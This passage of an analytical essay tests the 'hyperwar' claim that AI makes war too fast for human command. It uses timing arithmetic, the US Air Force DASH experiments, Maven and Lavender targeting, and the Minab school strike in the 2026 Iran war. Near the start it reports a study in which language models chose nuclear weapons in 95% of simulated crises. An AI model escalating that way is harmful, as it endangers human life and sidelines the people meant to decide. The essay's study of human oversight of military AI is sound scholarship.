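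Speed does not by itself force a counterattack, because software can withhold fire as quickly as it can order it. Altmann and Sauer allow that a swarm might evade instead. White, who fears a similar "flash war" between nuclear-armed states, wants automated systems to default to defensive or standby postures when they are uncertain. Militaries might not accept that default, since a swarm that holds fire may be destroyed. General-purpose language models may not be restrained either. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports a King's College London study in which such models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That result does not show whether people would have had time to overrule the models.

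GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* says the political scientist's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examined two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his point that fighting at machine speed may let a country win sooner but may also make it lose sooner. A government that expects to lose within hours may worry that it will have no time for a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. Even if no algorithm malfunctions, it might then take the dangerous step of adopting launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, or of authorising lower commanders in advance to fire.

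In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) presents both that case and several replies to it. Nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and militaries are slow to trust algorithms they cannot fully test because they want weapons that work. Faster detection of a launch could also give leaders more time to think. But *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated nuclear response because warning times are shrinking. Nearly all scholars see substantial risk in removing people from that decision.

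Horowitz thinks much depends on whether a country trusts its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure it could retaliate has less reason to accept the risks of automation. He also says there is too little evidence to settle the dispute, since states have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems. In the meantime, he suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which militaries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. In a trust dilemma, this could help as an inspection does, by giving each side more reason to believe that a stray drone was an accident.

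## The speed of an engagement and the speed of a command decision

The third premise of the hyperwar argument is that commanders, like gunners, run out of time to decide. Unless that is true, human command does not become nominal, even where speed wins engagements. The premise depends on inferring "no time to command" from "no time to decide whether to intercept", but the two kinds of decision have very different deadlines.

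An engagement decision determines what happens to one target. It holds until the weapon arrives, after which the crew can treat the next target differently. The time to make it runs out for physical reasons, as when a missile strikes or a launcher drives out of reach. A command decision determines where forces go, what they protect, what they may attack and how much they may lose. It can hold for months, because ships and ammunition have been moved and other people have changed their plans to fit it. The time to make it runs out when subordinates have to start acting on it, or when the enemy removes one of the options. If a fleet must refuel at sea on Friday and the tanker needs two days to get there, the admiral has until Wednesday to choose the meeting place.

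### A missile over the horizon

A ship under attack from a missile that skims the waves is a clear case of too little time, because the Earth's curve hides the missile until it is close. For a radar *h₁* metres above the sea and a missile at *h₂* metres, the radar can first see the missile at a distance of roughly:

radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√*h₁* + √*h₂*)

The radar horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. The 4.12 allows for the atmosphere slightly bending radar waves. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, the horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 270 metres per second, somewhat below the speed of sound, crosses that distance in about 100 seconds. One flying at 800 metres per second takes about 35 seconds.

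The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose the ship's system needs 10 seconds to detect, track and classify the missile. Suppose also that an interceptor has to hit the missile at least 3 km away to keep debris off the ship, and takes 5 seconds to fly that far.

| Seconds after the missile crosses the horizon | Missile at 270 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches the ship | 104 | 35 |
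| It is 3 km away | 93 | 31 |
| Last moment to launch an interceptor | 88 | 26 |
| Time left to decide, after 10 seconds of classification | 78 | 16 |

An officer may be able to ask whether a friendly aircraft is due from that direction and get an answer in 78 seconds, but probably not in 16. Both figures allow for only one shot. If she wants to see whether the first interceptor misses before she fires another, and that takes 5 seconds, she has 63 seconds to decide about the slower missile. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to leave about 3 seconds after the missile appeared, before the system had finished classifying it. The first premise is therefore right for the faster missile, and any human judgment has to come earlier.

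Commanders have plenty of time to make the command decision before the engagement. A ship steaming at 15 knots needs an hour to cover the 28 km that the faster missile crosses in 35 seconds, so they can foresee its approach to a hostile coast. Suppose the fleet commander learns on Monday that the enemy has moved missile batteries to that coast, and that the ship will come within their range on Thursday. However fast the missiles fly, she has most of three days to decide whether the convoy the ship is escorting is worth the risk or should go another way. The captain also has until Thursday to choose the settings for the ship's defences, including whether they may fire without human approval.

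The commander can also give the crew more time. If she keeps a radar aircraft 1,000 metres above the ship, the horizon moves out to about 140 km. The slower missile then needs almost nine minutes to arrive and the faster one about three, so the officer who had 16 seconds has about two and a half minutes. This assumes that the enemy fires from beyond 140 km and that the aircraft's radar can pick out the missile against the sea. If a crew has no time to decide, that may be because of where someone chose to send the aircraft days earlier, with plenty of time to consider it.

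### From the gunner to the commander

Writers on hyperwar often shift between engagement decisions and command decisions without saying so. Husain and Allen expect machines to minimise human decision-making in "the vast majority of processes traditionally required to wage war". In the journal *PRISM* in 2021, Husain described a kind of conflict in which automation would "collapse the decision action loop" and in time leave people little control over "most decisions".

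Machines could make "most decisions" by count while humans kept command. If software makes 1,000 decisions to intercept and an admiral makes one decision to sail, machines have made 99.9% of the decisions, but the admiral's decision determined whether the other 1,000 would arise.

A summary of Allen and Husain's 2021 talk from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, is similarly general. It says the time needed to complete the OODA loop may fall "to near zero". That is almost true already for the crew facing the faster missile. The fleet commander, however, would have to hear about the batteries, weigh the convoy against the danger and get the ships onto a new course almost instantly. Software might speed up the decision, but it would not make the ships turn faster.

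The same shift occurs in Husain and Allen's argument about massing force. It starts from a command decision, the choice of where and when to attack, but concludes that with machines "a large group of sensors and shooters can be coordinated instantaneously". That coordination comes after someone has chosen where to attack.

Planning even the smallest ground operations still takes hours. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning tool for US Army squads and platoons, tested with about ten simulated soldiers on each side. Corbett requires the tool to return results within six hours because small units generally plan on about that timescale, though he expects AI to shorten it. A squad leader may have an afternoon to decide how to approach a village, but the firefight itself can be over in minutes.

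Fast engagements alone therefore don't show that the commander will run out of time to decide. That could happen if engagements add up to a result before she can act, or if automated staff work speeds up the decisions made above the level of individual engagements.

### When engagements add up

Suppose a commander has 200 interceptors to defend a port and an airfield, and she has not said how many each may use. The airfield needs at least 100. Drones attack the port at a rate of ten a minute, and the software fires two interceptors at each one. After five minutes the stock falls below 100, and she can no longer protect both places. If her staff need three minutes to notice and report the problem, and an order takes a minute to reach the battery, she has one minute to decide:

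decision time = (stock − amount to keep) ÷ rate of use − reporting time − time to carry out the order

= (200 − 100) ÷ 20 − 3 − 1 = 1 minute

If she misses that minute, the port's defences will have determined what happens to the airfield, although nobody compared the two. Commanders can lose command to a machine in this way. It could also happen through escalation, as in the crisis Altmann and Sauer fear, where two swarms begin a battle before either government has chosen to fight.

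The calculation does not depend on the speed of each interception, however. Ten slow drones a minute would empty the stock as quickly as ten supersonic missiles a minute. The commander's time to decide depends on the number of engagements relative to her reserve, so the danger is greatest where the reserve is small and the attacks come in bulk. With 2,000 interceptors and the same attack, she would have 91 minutes. She could also have told the battery the day before to stop at 100, which would have kept the choice with her however fast the drones came.

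Johnson gives a more general version of this defence. He argues that restricting AI to tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects, because so many forces will come to depend on it. But he thinks this makes human involvement more important. The port and the airfield show why he could be right. When fighting can use up a reserve in minutes, somebody has to think about the reserve before the fighting starts.

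### A plan in under a minute

Software may also speed up decisions at headquarters. If one side's software can write in a minute the plans that a staff writes in a morning, that side could rearrange its forces while its opponent is still deciding how to respond to the old arrangement. The best-known evidence for such speed comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments.

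In the third sprint, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, six companies and an in-house team built software to produce courses of action, the outline plans from which a commander chooses. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same problems, which included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose own base was damaged, and protecting a disabled warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The Air Force rated 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's.

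That comparison is between the best tool and typical human performance. The speeds are also approximate. The same account describes the software as "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes by 90% would leave nearly two minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, added more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). None of the tools was ready for operational use. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to work with unfamiliar, unclassified data and about 20 pages of background documents, and some forgot parts of the documents. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets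 and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand.

The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays themselves. Weather had already caused trouble in the second sprint, where software produced ten plans in about eight seconds and human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), some of the machine plans contained subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the conditions. An assessment quoted by DefenseScoop put the software's error rate on par with people's after only two weeks of development.

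The sprint shows that software can do a slow piece of staff work very quickly, at least when someone has prepared the data. But it measured the time taken to draft options, which comes before the commander decides. If she must decide within an hour, a staff that needs 19 minutes leaves her 41, while software that needs one minute leaves her 59, so her own side's software gives her more time to command. The threat comes from an enemy who has the software when she does not, and even he needs time to carry out his plans. Moving a squadron to another base might take a day, even if software writes the plan in a minute.

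Checking uses up some of the time the software saves. Officers who have spent 19 minutes building a plan know its weaknesses, but they have to look for them in a plan that arrives finished. If each check takes three minutes, ten machine plans need 30 minutes of checking, longer than the human staff in the second sprint took to write three plans. An officer could reject several at a glance, but she would miss the subtle mistakes. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in the third sprint, described some of the software's output as "80% solutions", good enough to start from.

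Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for developing an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes, a plan would take just over four hours. Cutting one step to a minute through automation would save 18 minutes, or 7%, while doing the same for all 13 would cut the total to 13 minutes. The real steps surely differ in length, but the example shows why linking tools together matters more than a fast result on one step.

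In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools that sorted incoming information, matched available forces to each problem and drew up courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team had previously needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one officer's estimate, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

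It is also some of the better evidence for the third premise, because it shows how faster staff work could put pressure on a commander. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a battle manager's job is to package the options for the general, who has the authority to choose. If a general who used to receive one package an hour starts receiving six, the time she has for each falls from up to an hour to ten minutes.

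But she doesn't have to make all six decisions herself. Most will concern particular targets or aircraft, and she can let subordinates settle those within limits she has set. She still needs to decide only once this week which kinds of target matter most, even though the staff works faster. If she insists on approving every package, she creates her own shortage of time, like the leaders Simonetti and Tripodi worry about.

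Armed forces are already using such tools outside experiments. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks describes Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026 that continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds. The article predicts that software will gather and compare much of the information that large staffs now handle, while commanders will still make decisions about risk and cost. It warns against cutting experienced officers as the routine work disappears. A headquarters that cut them would have fewer people able to find hidden flaws in a plan, so checking the plan would take longer even though writing it took less time.

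The Air Force has since begun to test something closer to command. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, describes a sprint in which the rules of engagement changed while the crew worked, but gives no timings. Ohlund wants problems that force people to weigh trade-offs and make decisions where there is "no perfect answer". Such problems will be harder to score, because evaluators can check whether a bomber has enough fuel to reach a bridge more easily than they can judge whether the bridge justified using a bomber.

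### Command as collective work

Anthony King, a sociologist who studies armed forces, separates calculation from judgment. He argues that AI can automate particular staff functions, such as comparing routes, but is not about to take over command. His book *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) draws on 126 people in the armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies of the United States, Britain and Israel. He likens AI's role in planning to that of map-making. A better map lets a general plan marches she couldn't plan without it, but she still has to decide where to go.

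King also argues that faster strikes can produce slower campaigns. Constant surveillance and accurate long-range weapons make it dangerous to gather troops or move them in the open, so armies dig in and wear each other down. He points to the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, which lasted about ten months. If he is right, engagements can speed up while campaigns slow down, which would weaken a premise that infers the pace of one from the pace of the other. The war in Ukraine has also been slow for other reasons, including minefields and shell shortages, so it is unclear how much of the slowness comes from better sensors.

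King sees command as the work of a group. At his book launch, reported by the University of Exeter, he described civilian technicians working alongside military staff in operational headquarters to build the data systems and algorithms that commanders use. A machine's recommendation therefore depends on many people's choices, such as which data to include and how confident the software must be before it flags a target. King concludes that even when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice".

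In a review of the book, Alnajar replies that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight, and cites King's own evidence from Gaza. An Israeli system called Gospel raised the number of targets there from between 50 and 100 a year to 100 a day, and officers using another system, Lavender, had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male. Alnajar argues that at that pace people only ratify the algorithm's selections.

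Both can be right, because they are about different decisions. Suppose a headquarters decides in March, after weeks of consideration, that officers may approve a target after a 20-second check. That is a command decision. An officer who approves a target under that rule in June is making an engagement decision, and she may exercise almost no judgment. King's phrase "collective human choice" describes the headquarters' decision well but is a poor description of the officer's. The phrase can also make the adoption of the rule sound more deliberate than it was, since an organisation may slide into 20-second checks without anyone deciding on them.

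Another speaker at the launch, Simona Soare, thought King had underestimated what AI could do. Drawing on her experiments and simulations with armed forces, she suggested that AI might soon filter large amounts of data in ways that shaped, or perhaps determined, how a commander thinks. King's evidence covers what armed forces had done by the time he wrote, so it cannot rule that out. But Soare's worry does not depend on speed. A fleet commander with three days to decide about the convoy could spend all of them studying a picture of the coast assembled by software, without ever learning what the software had left out.

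## Sensor-to-shooter times measured in recent wars

The example of a ship under missile attack shows that combat can be too fast for human reaction, the first premise of the hyperwar argument, but its numbers are calculated from geometry. Figures from real wars are harder to interpret because armies, companies and journalists start and stop the clock at different events. One figure may cover the time from a drone's first sighting of a target to an explosion, while another covers only the minutes that software needs to compile a target list. Many leave out the time an officer takes to approve a strike, and some of the most quoted figures count strikes per day, which doesn't measure how long anyone had to decide.

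### Time per target and targets per day

Latency is the time that one target spends in the process, for example from detection to strike. Throughput is the number of targets that the process completes in a given period. A headquarters can have high throughput and long latency at once. If it needs ten days to prepare each target but works on 1,000 of them in parallel, it completes 100 a day. Operations researchers call the relationship Little's law:

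targets in progress = targets completed per day × days each target spends in the process

So calculating decision time from a strike rate also requires knowing how many people shared the work and when they started. Two examples show how much the result depends on these facts.

Suppose five cells, each a small team that can approve strikes, split 1,000 targets and do all the work on them within the same 24 hours. They have 5 × 24 × 60 = 7,200 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes per target, which would be just enough time for the air operations officer's seven-minute check. The number of cells is hypothetical, and with 20 cells each target would get almost half an hour.

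Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that 1,000 tactical decisions an hour became a goal for users of Maven, the US military's main targeting software, and describes it as one decision every 3.6 seconds. That is the time between decisions, not the time a person spends on each one. If 20 people shared the 1,000 decisions equally, each would make 50 an hour and have 72 seconds for each. If each decision needed a seven-minute check, the headquarters would need about 117 people checking at once to keep up that rate.

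The 72 seconds come from a chosen goal and the number of people assigned to meet it, and the enemy is not a factor in either calculation.

### Goals and exercise claims

After the air wars of the 1990s, American commanders wanted to hit unexpected targets before they moved away. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, said he wanted to destroy such targets within "single-digit minutes". This goal covered the whole chain, including approval. The 2003 strike aimed at Saddam Hussein took about an hour. Vision of Humanity says forces have long since beaten Jumper's benchmark but cites no timed strike as evidence.

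Some comparisons make the change look larger than it was. In *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, says that the time from collecting intelligence to bombing could reach six months in the Second World War and Vietnam. That delay is workable for a factory, which analysts can photograph, study and schedule for attack, but Jumper was concerned with targets that can drive away. Even in the 1940s, a fighter pilot who saw a train could attack it within minutes, so comparing six months with a few minutes partly compares two kinds of target. Jones also says that AI recommends targets "quicker in some ways than the speed of thought", but he gives no measurement for that.

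US Army officials said that in the 2020 Project Convergence exercise in the Arizona desert, passing a target from sensor to shooter took about 20 seconds, down from about 20 minutes. In an exercise, however, the organisers can have the networks connected, the guns loaded and the permission to fire settled before the clock starts. The 20-second figure is evidence of how fast data can travel and software can match a weapon to a target, but it is little evidence of how long an officer would need to find out whether the target was real.

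Another exercise series, Scarlet Dragon, has tested Maven since 2020. According to Vision of Humanity, 20 soldiers using the system handled a workload that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison is about labour and doesn't show latency or review time. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* uses the same numbers to describe the 2026 war with Iran, where AI "apparently" cut the team to about 20. If the figure came from the exercise, it isn't separate evidence about combat.

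### Artillery and drones in Ukraine

In 2022, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, published combat figures drawing on data from Ukraine's general staff. It found that Russian guns could open fire roughly three to five minutes after a drone spotted a target if the drone crew worked directly with the battery. When other sources reported the target, it took about half an hour. These times run from sighting to firing, so they include any time spent getting permission to fire.

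Three to five minutes is less than the officer's seven, which supports the first premise. Gun crews also have good reason to hurry, since an enemy battery may move soon after firing. But the faster time seems to come more from a shorter chain of people than from automation, because a drone operator who can talk to the gunners doesn't have to send his report through two headquarters.

The Ukrainian fire-control software GIS Arta, which assigns each target to a gun well placed to hit it, reportedly cut the time to fire from about 20 minutes to about one. That is a wartime claim about a favoured system, not the result of a controlled trial, and it does not show how much of that minute goes to a human decision. A witness at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans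 can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Even if that is right, it leaves time for many kinds of review.

Vision of Humanity reports that small Ukrainian attack drones can use AI to lock onto a target and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. It gives a speed of 300 km/h for one new Ukrainian model, which would cover 500 metres in six seconds. No pilot could review much in that time, but the software takes over because Russian jamming cuts the radio link, and the pilot can choose the target before the drone locks on. Russia's Lancet drone can reportedly pick its own targets from categories set in advance, which is closer to what hyperwar writers expect.

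Ukraine's drone crews can also inflict many casualties without rushing any single decision, because many crews work at the same time. Vision of Humanity reports that drones caused 96% of 35,551 Russian casualties in March 2026, or about 1,100 a day. Even at that rate, a pilot could watch one trench for an hour before attacking.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

An Israeli intelligence officer, one of six who spoke to the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, said he spent 20 seconds on each target produced by the Lavender software. That time runs from when he turned to a name to when he approved it. It excludes finding the man, choosing a weapon and carrying out the strike. The figure is one man's estimate, but it is one of the few that measure human approval directly.

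The officers checked that the target was male because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad do not recruit women. This check could catch a woman selected by mistake, but not a man whom the software had wrongly linked to Hamas.

The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. Neither side published timing records, which would settle the matter.

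Hamas probably didn't force the army to limit checks to 20 seconds. A man's location can change within minutes, but his membership in an armed group usually doesn't, so an analyst can check it long before anyone knows where he is. Longer checks would have taken much more time in total because the list was so long. Lavender at one point marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day could review them all in less than two days at 20 seconds each, but would need 27 days at seven minutes each. An army at war may be unwilling to wait that long or find more analysts, but that is a decision about how many people to attack and how soon.

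### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Its strike rate became the usual evidence for the claim that AI had made war too fast to supervise. Most of the numbers come from US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. Defense One (2026) gives CENTCOM's total for the first 24 hours, and WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* gives the total a day later. Later totals come from Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* and two CENTCOM publications, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and the 6 April *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

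| Time since the war began | Targets struck, in total | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 | Defense One |
| 48 hours | more than 1,250 | about 250 | WDEF |
| About 100 hours | close to 2,000 | about 350 | Gulf News |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | about 450 | CENTCOM |
| To 6 April | more than 13,000 | about 280 | CENTCOM |

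The only figure for the first 12 hours is weaker. Gulf News, citing an unnamed analysis, reports nearly 900 strike sorties. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, which may hit several targets or none, so the number can't be converted into a count of targets.

The averages are rough because the totals are rounded, but rounding can't explain the drop of about three quarters on the second day. A drop that large suggests that 1,000 a day was not the speed at which the headquarters could find and approve targets. Crews had to rest and aircraft had to rearm, which may explain part of the drop. The first day's targets also came from a stock that planners had built up before the war. At a press conference covered in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the operation the culmination of "months and in some cases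 years of deliberate planning" against that set of targets.

Strike rate alone doesn't show how long people had to decide, because targets can be approved in advance. The 7.2 minutes in the earlier illustration assumed that the five cells did all their approving on the day of the strikes. If they had instead worked through the 1,000 targets over the previous 60 working days, at eight hours a day, they would have had 2,400 hours between them, or 2.4 hours per target. That is 20 times as long, for the same number of strikes in the same 24 hours. To learn how long people had, an investigator would need the date and length of each approval, which the Pentagon has not published.

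A target list prepared early can go out of date, because facts on the ground can change between approval and the strike. A careful force would check each target again shortly before attacking. Rechecking 1,000 targets at seven minutes each would take 117 hours of work, which five teams could finish in about a day and 20 teams in under six hours.

There is one published time for a single strike in this war, the American and Israeli attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates, said the strike took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from acquiring the target to completion, according to Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds ‘kill chain’ in US attacks on Iran*. The centre also said that, before the strike, software did about 90 minutes of analysis that would have taken 328 people 100 days. Akita gives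 no method for either number and reports no confirmation from either government, so a time exact to the second deserves suspicion. People reportedly gave final approval, but nobody has said how long that took. If the 11-minute figure is right, even this strike took longer than Jumper's goal of single-digit minutes.

### What Maven made faster

Maven grew out of a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in satellite and drone imagery. Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data input. It classifies objects, attaches a confidence score to each detection, and proposes weapons and ranked courses of action. An officer then authorises a strike or sends the proposal to someone more senior, which makes the system a decision aid by the definitions used here.

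Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, has made the best-known official statements about the command's speed. In a video message quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), he said that AI tools help his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". Elsewhere he spoke of processes that used to take hours and sometimes days. Vision of Humanity reads this as apparent confirmation that the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour had been met. But sifting data happens before the decision, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that Cooper also said people make the final decisions on what to strike and when.

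*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, cites unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry. They said that staff in earlier conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which includes judging how each target fits the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. That time does not include approval by lawyers and commanders, which comes afterwards.

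The time saving is large and plausible. As with the planning software in the US Air Force's DASH experiments, it gives reviewers more time only if the headquarters doesn't use the saved hours to add targets. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at RUSI, told The National (*AI at war in Iran*, 2026) that the faster tempo had put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly.

Reviewers had many errors to catch. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests, Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since, and recognising a truck in a photograph is easier to test than deciding whether to bomb it. The worst known error of the campaign, however, had little to do with recognising objects.

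### The school at Minab

On 28 February, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Other reports give a death toll above 170. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps military compound. Walls and separate entrances appear to have divided it from the base by 2017, and satellite images from 2018 show painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings.

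The officials told Bloomberg that one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. As a result, they said, the site was still labelled as a Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

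Time pressure was also a factor. The administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which the officials said left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that look for risks to civilians, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. A review would normally have included mapping the civilians around the target, but it is unclear whether it would have exposed the error.

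The staff cut affects review as much as the compressed schedule does. Suppose a civilian-harm review takes two hours and the list has 1,000 targets. Ten people working eight hours a day would need 25 days, which is feasible for an operation planned over months, but one person would need 250 days.

The available reporting does not establish that software chose the school by itself, according to The New Indian Express, which describes AI as one part of a larger human process. In EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), retired US general David Petraeus gave his opinion that a person made the final decision. A US senator quoted in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* went further and saw no reason to believe that AI had any part in targeting, though she wanted proof. The officials' accounts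 suggest that AI did have a part.

Official inquiries have settled less than press coverage suggests. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a finding that would stand whether or not AI was involved. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another at Lamerd were war crimes.

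The congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 did not establish who approved this target or how long that person looked at it, because none of the witnesses was in a position to say. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and nobody from the Pentagon. Oliverio reports that they warned more generally that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI.

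The Pentagon's own report might answer both questions. Officials described it for months as nearly complete, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the department planned to withhold it until after the elections. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic.

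### Which steps shrank, and who set the deadline

Sorting the main figures by the steps they cover shows how little of the evidence concerns approval.

| Figure | Clock runs from and to | Setting | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, Project Convergence | Sensor data to a weapon ready to fire | Exercise | Length not reported |
| 3 to 5 minutes, Russian artillery | Drone sighting to firing | Combat | Included, not timed separately |
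| 20 seconds, Lavender | Opening a proposed target to approving it | Combat | This is the approval |
| Several minutes, Maven | Preparing a list of proposed targets | Planning for combat | Not included |
| 11 minutes 23 seconds, Khamenei strike | Acquiring the target to completing the strike | Combat, unverified | Reportedly included, length unknown |

The clearest time reductions are in combining data, compiling lists and matching weapons to targets. Flight times have not shrunk in the same way, and a cruise missile flying at 800 km/h still needs an hour to cover 800 kilometres. Approval became very short in at least one reported case, Lavender, because the person did less checking rather than the same checking faster.

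Whether the enemy forced people to hurry depends on what would have happened if they had waited. The building at Minab had stood in the same place for years, so a reviewer could have checked recent satellite images weeks before the war, or the planners could have moved that strike to the second day. In the formula for decision time, the option expired at the hour the United States had chosen to attack.

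Surprise is a reason to fire many weapons on the same day, but it doesn't explain why nobody could have checked the target list the month before. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. When strikes are spread over a week, ships leave port, launchers disperse and commanders go into hiding. Iran's likely reaction did impose a deadline for hitting those targets, and some of the 13,000 strikes must have been against things that were about to move. The need for surprise applies least to a building, because it cannot move.

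Iran's own missile and drone attacks limited response time more directly, because defenders cannot delay a drone that is already close. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army's investigation, which CBS News obtained and described in *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, found that American and allied forces intercepted most of the weapons Iran launched but did not detect this one.

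Even there, the defence failed because no sensor warned the soldiers, not because human judgment was slow. The post lay about 65 miles from Iran, and a drone flying at 180 km/h would take about 35 minutes to cover that distance. Soldiers told CBS News that before the war they had seen intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list, and a surviving officer has alleged that his superiors ignored warnings about its thin fortifications. If they are right, the Army had weeks to move or protect the soldiers.

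## Whether time pressure makes people defer to machines

The fourth premise of the hyperwar argument is that a commander without time to review a machine's proposal can only accept it. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this by giving people advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and varying how long they have to answer. In several of these experiments, people relied on the advice more under a time limit, but they still rejected much of it and often answered with time to spare.

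### Reasonable, biased and forced deference

An officer who approves a proposal without checking it may be doing something sensible. Her deference is reasonable if the machine is more likely to be right than she would be in the time she has left:

machine's accuracy > person's accuracy in the time left

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports that people solving logic puzzles alone under time pressure scored 0.51 on average, where 1 is perfect, while the AI scored 0.70. Anyone who had to choose between copying the AI and working alone should therefore have copied it. But people who could see the AI's answer and also work on the puzzle scored 0.74 under the same pressure, so even a hurried look at the puzzle added something.

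The inequality treats every mistake as equally bad, which is fine for puzzles but not for air strikes. The officer can also refuse the proposal and let the launcher go. Suppose the software is right about 90% of launchers, and bombing the wrong vehicle does 20 times as much harm as destroying a launcher does good. Ten unchecked strikes would then do 9 units of good and 20 of harm, so she should refuse. She should approve without a check only if:

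machine's accuracy > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

If a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, she should approve only if the software is right more than 95% of the time. If it does only five times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 83%. When she runs out of time, she can still either approve or refuse, and the better choice depends on the stakes.

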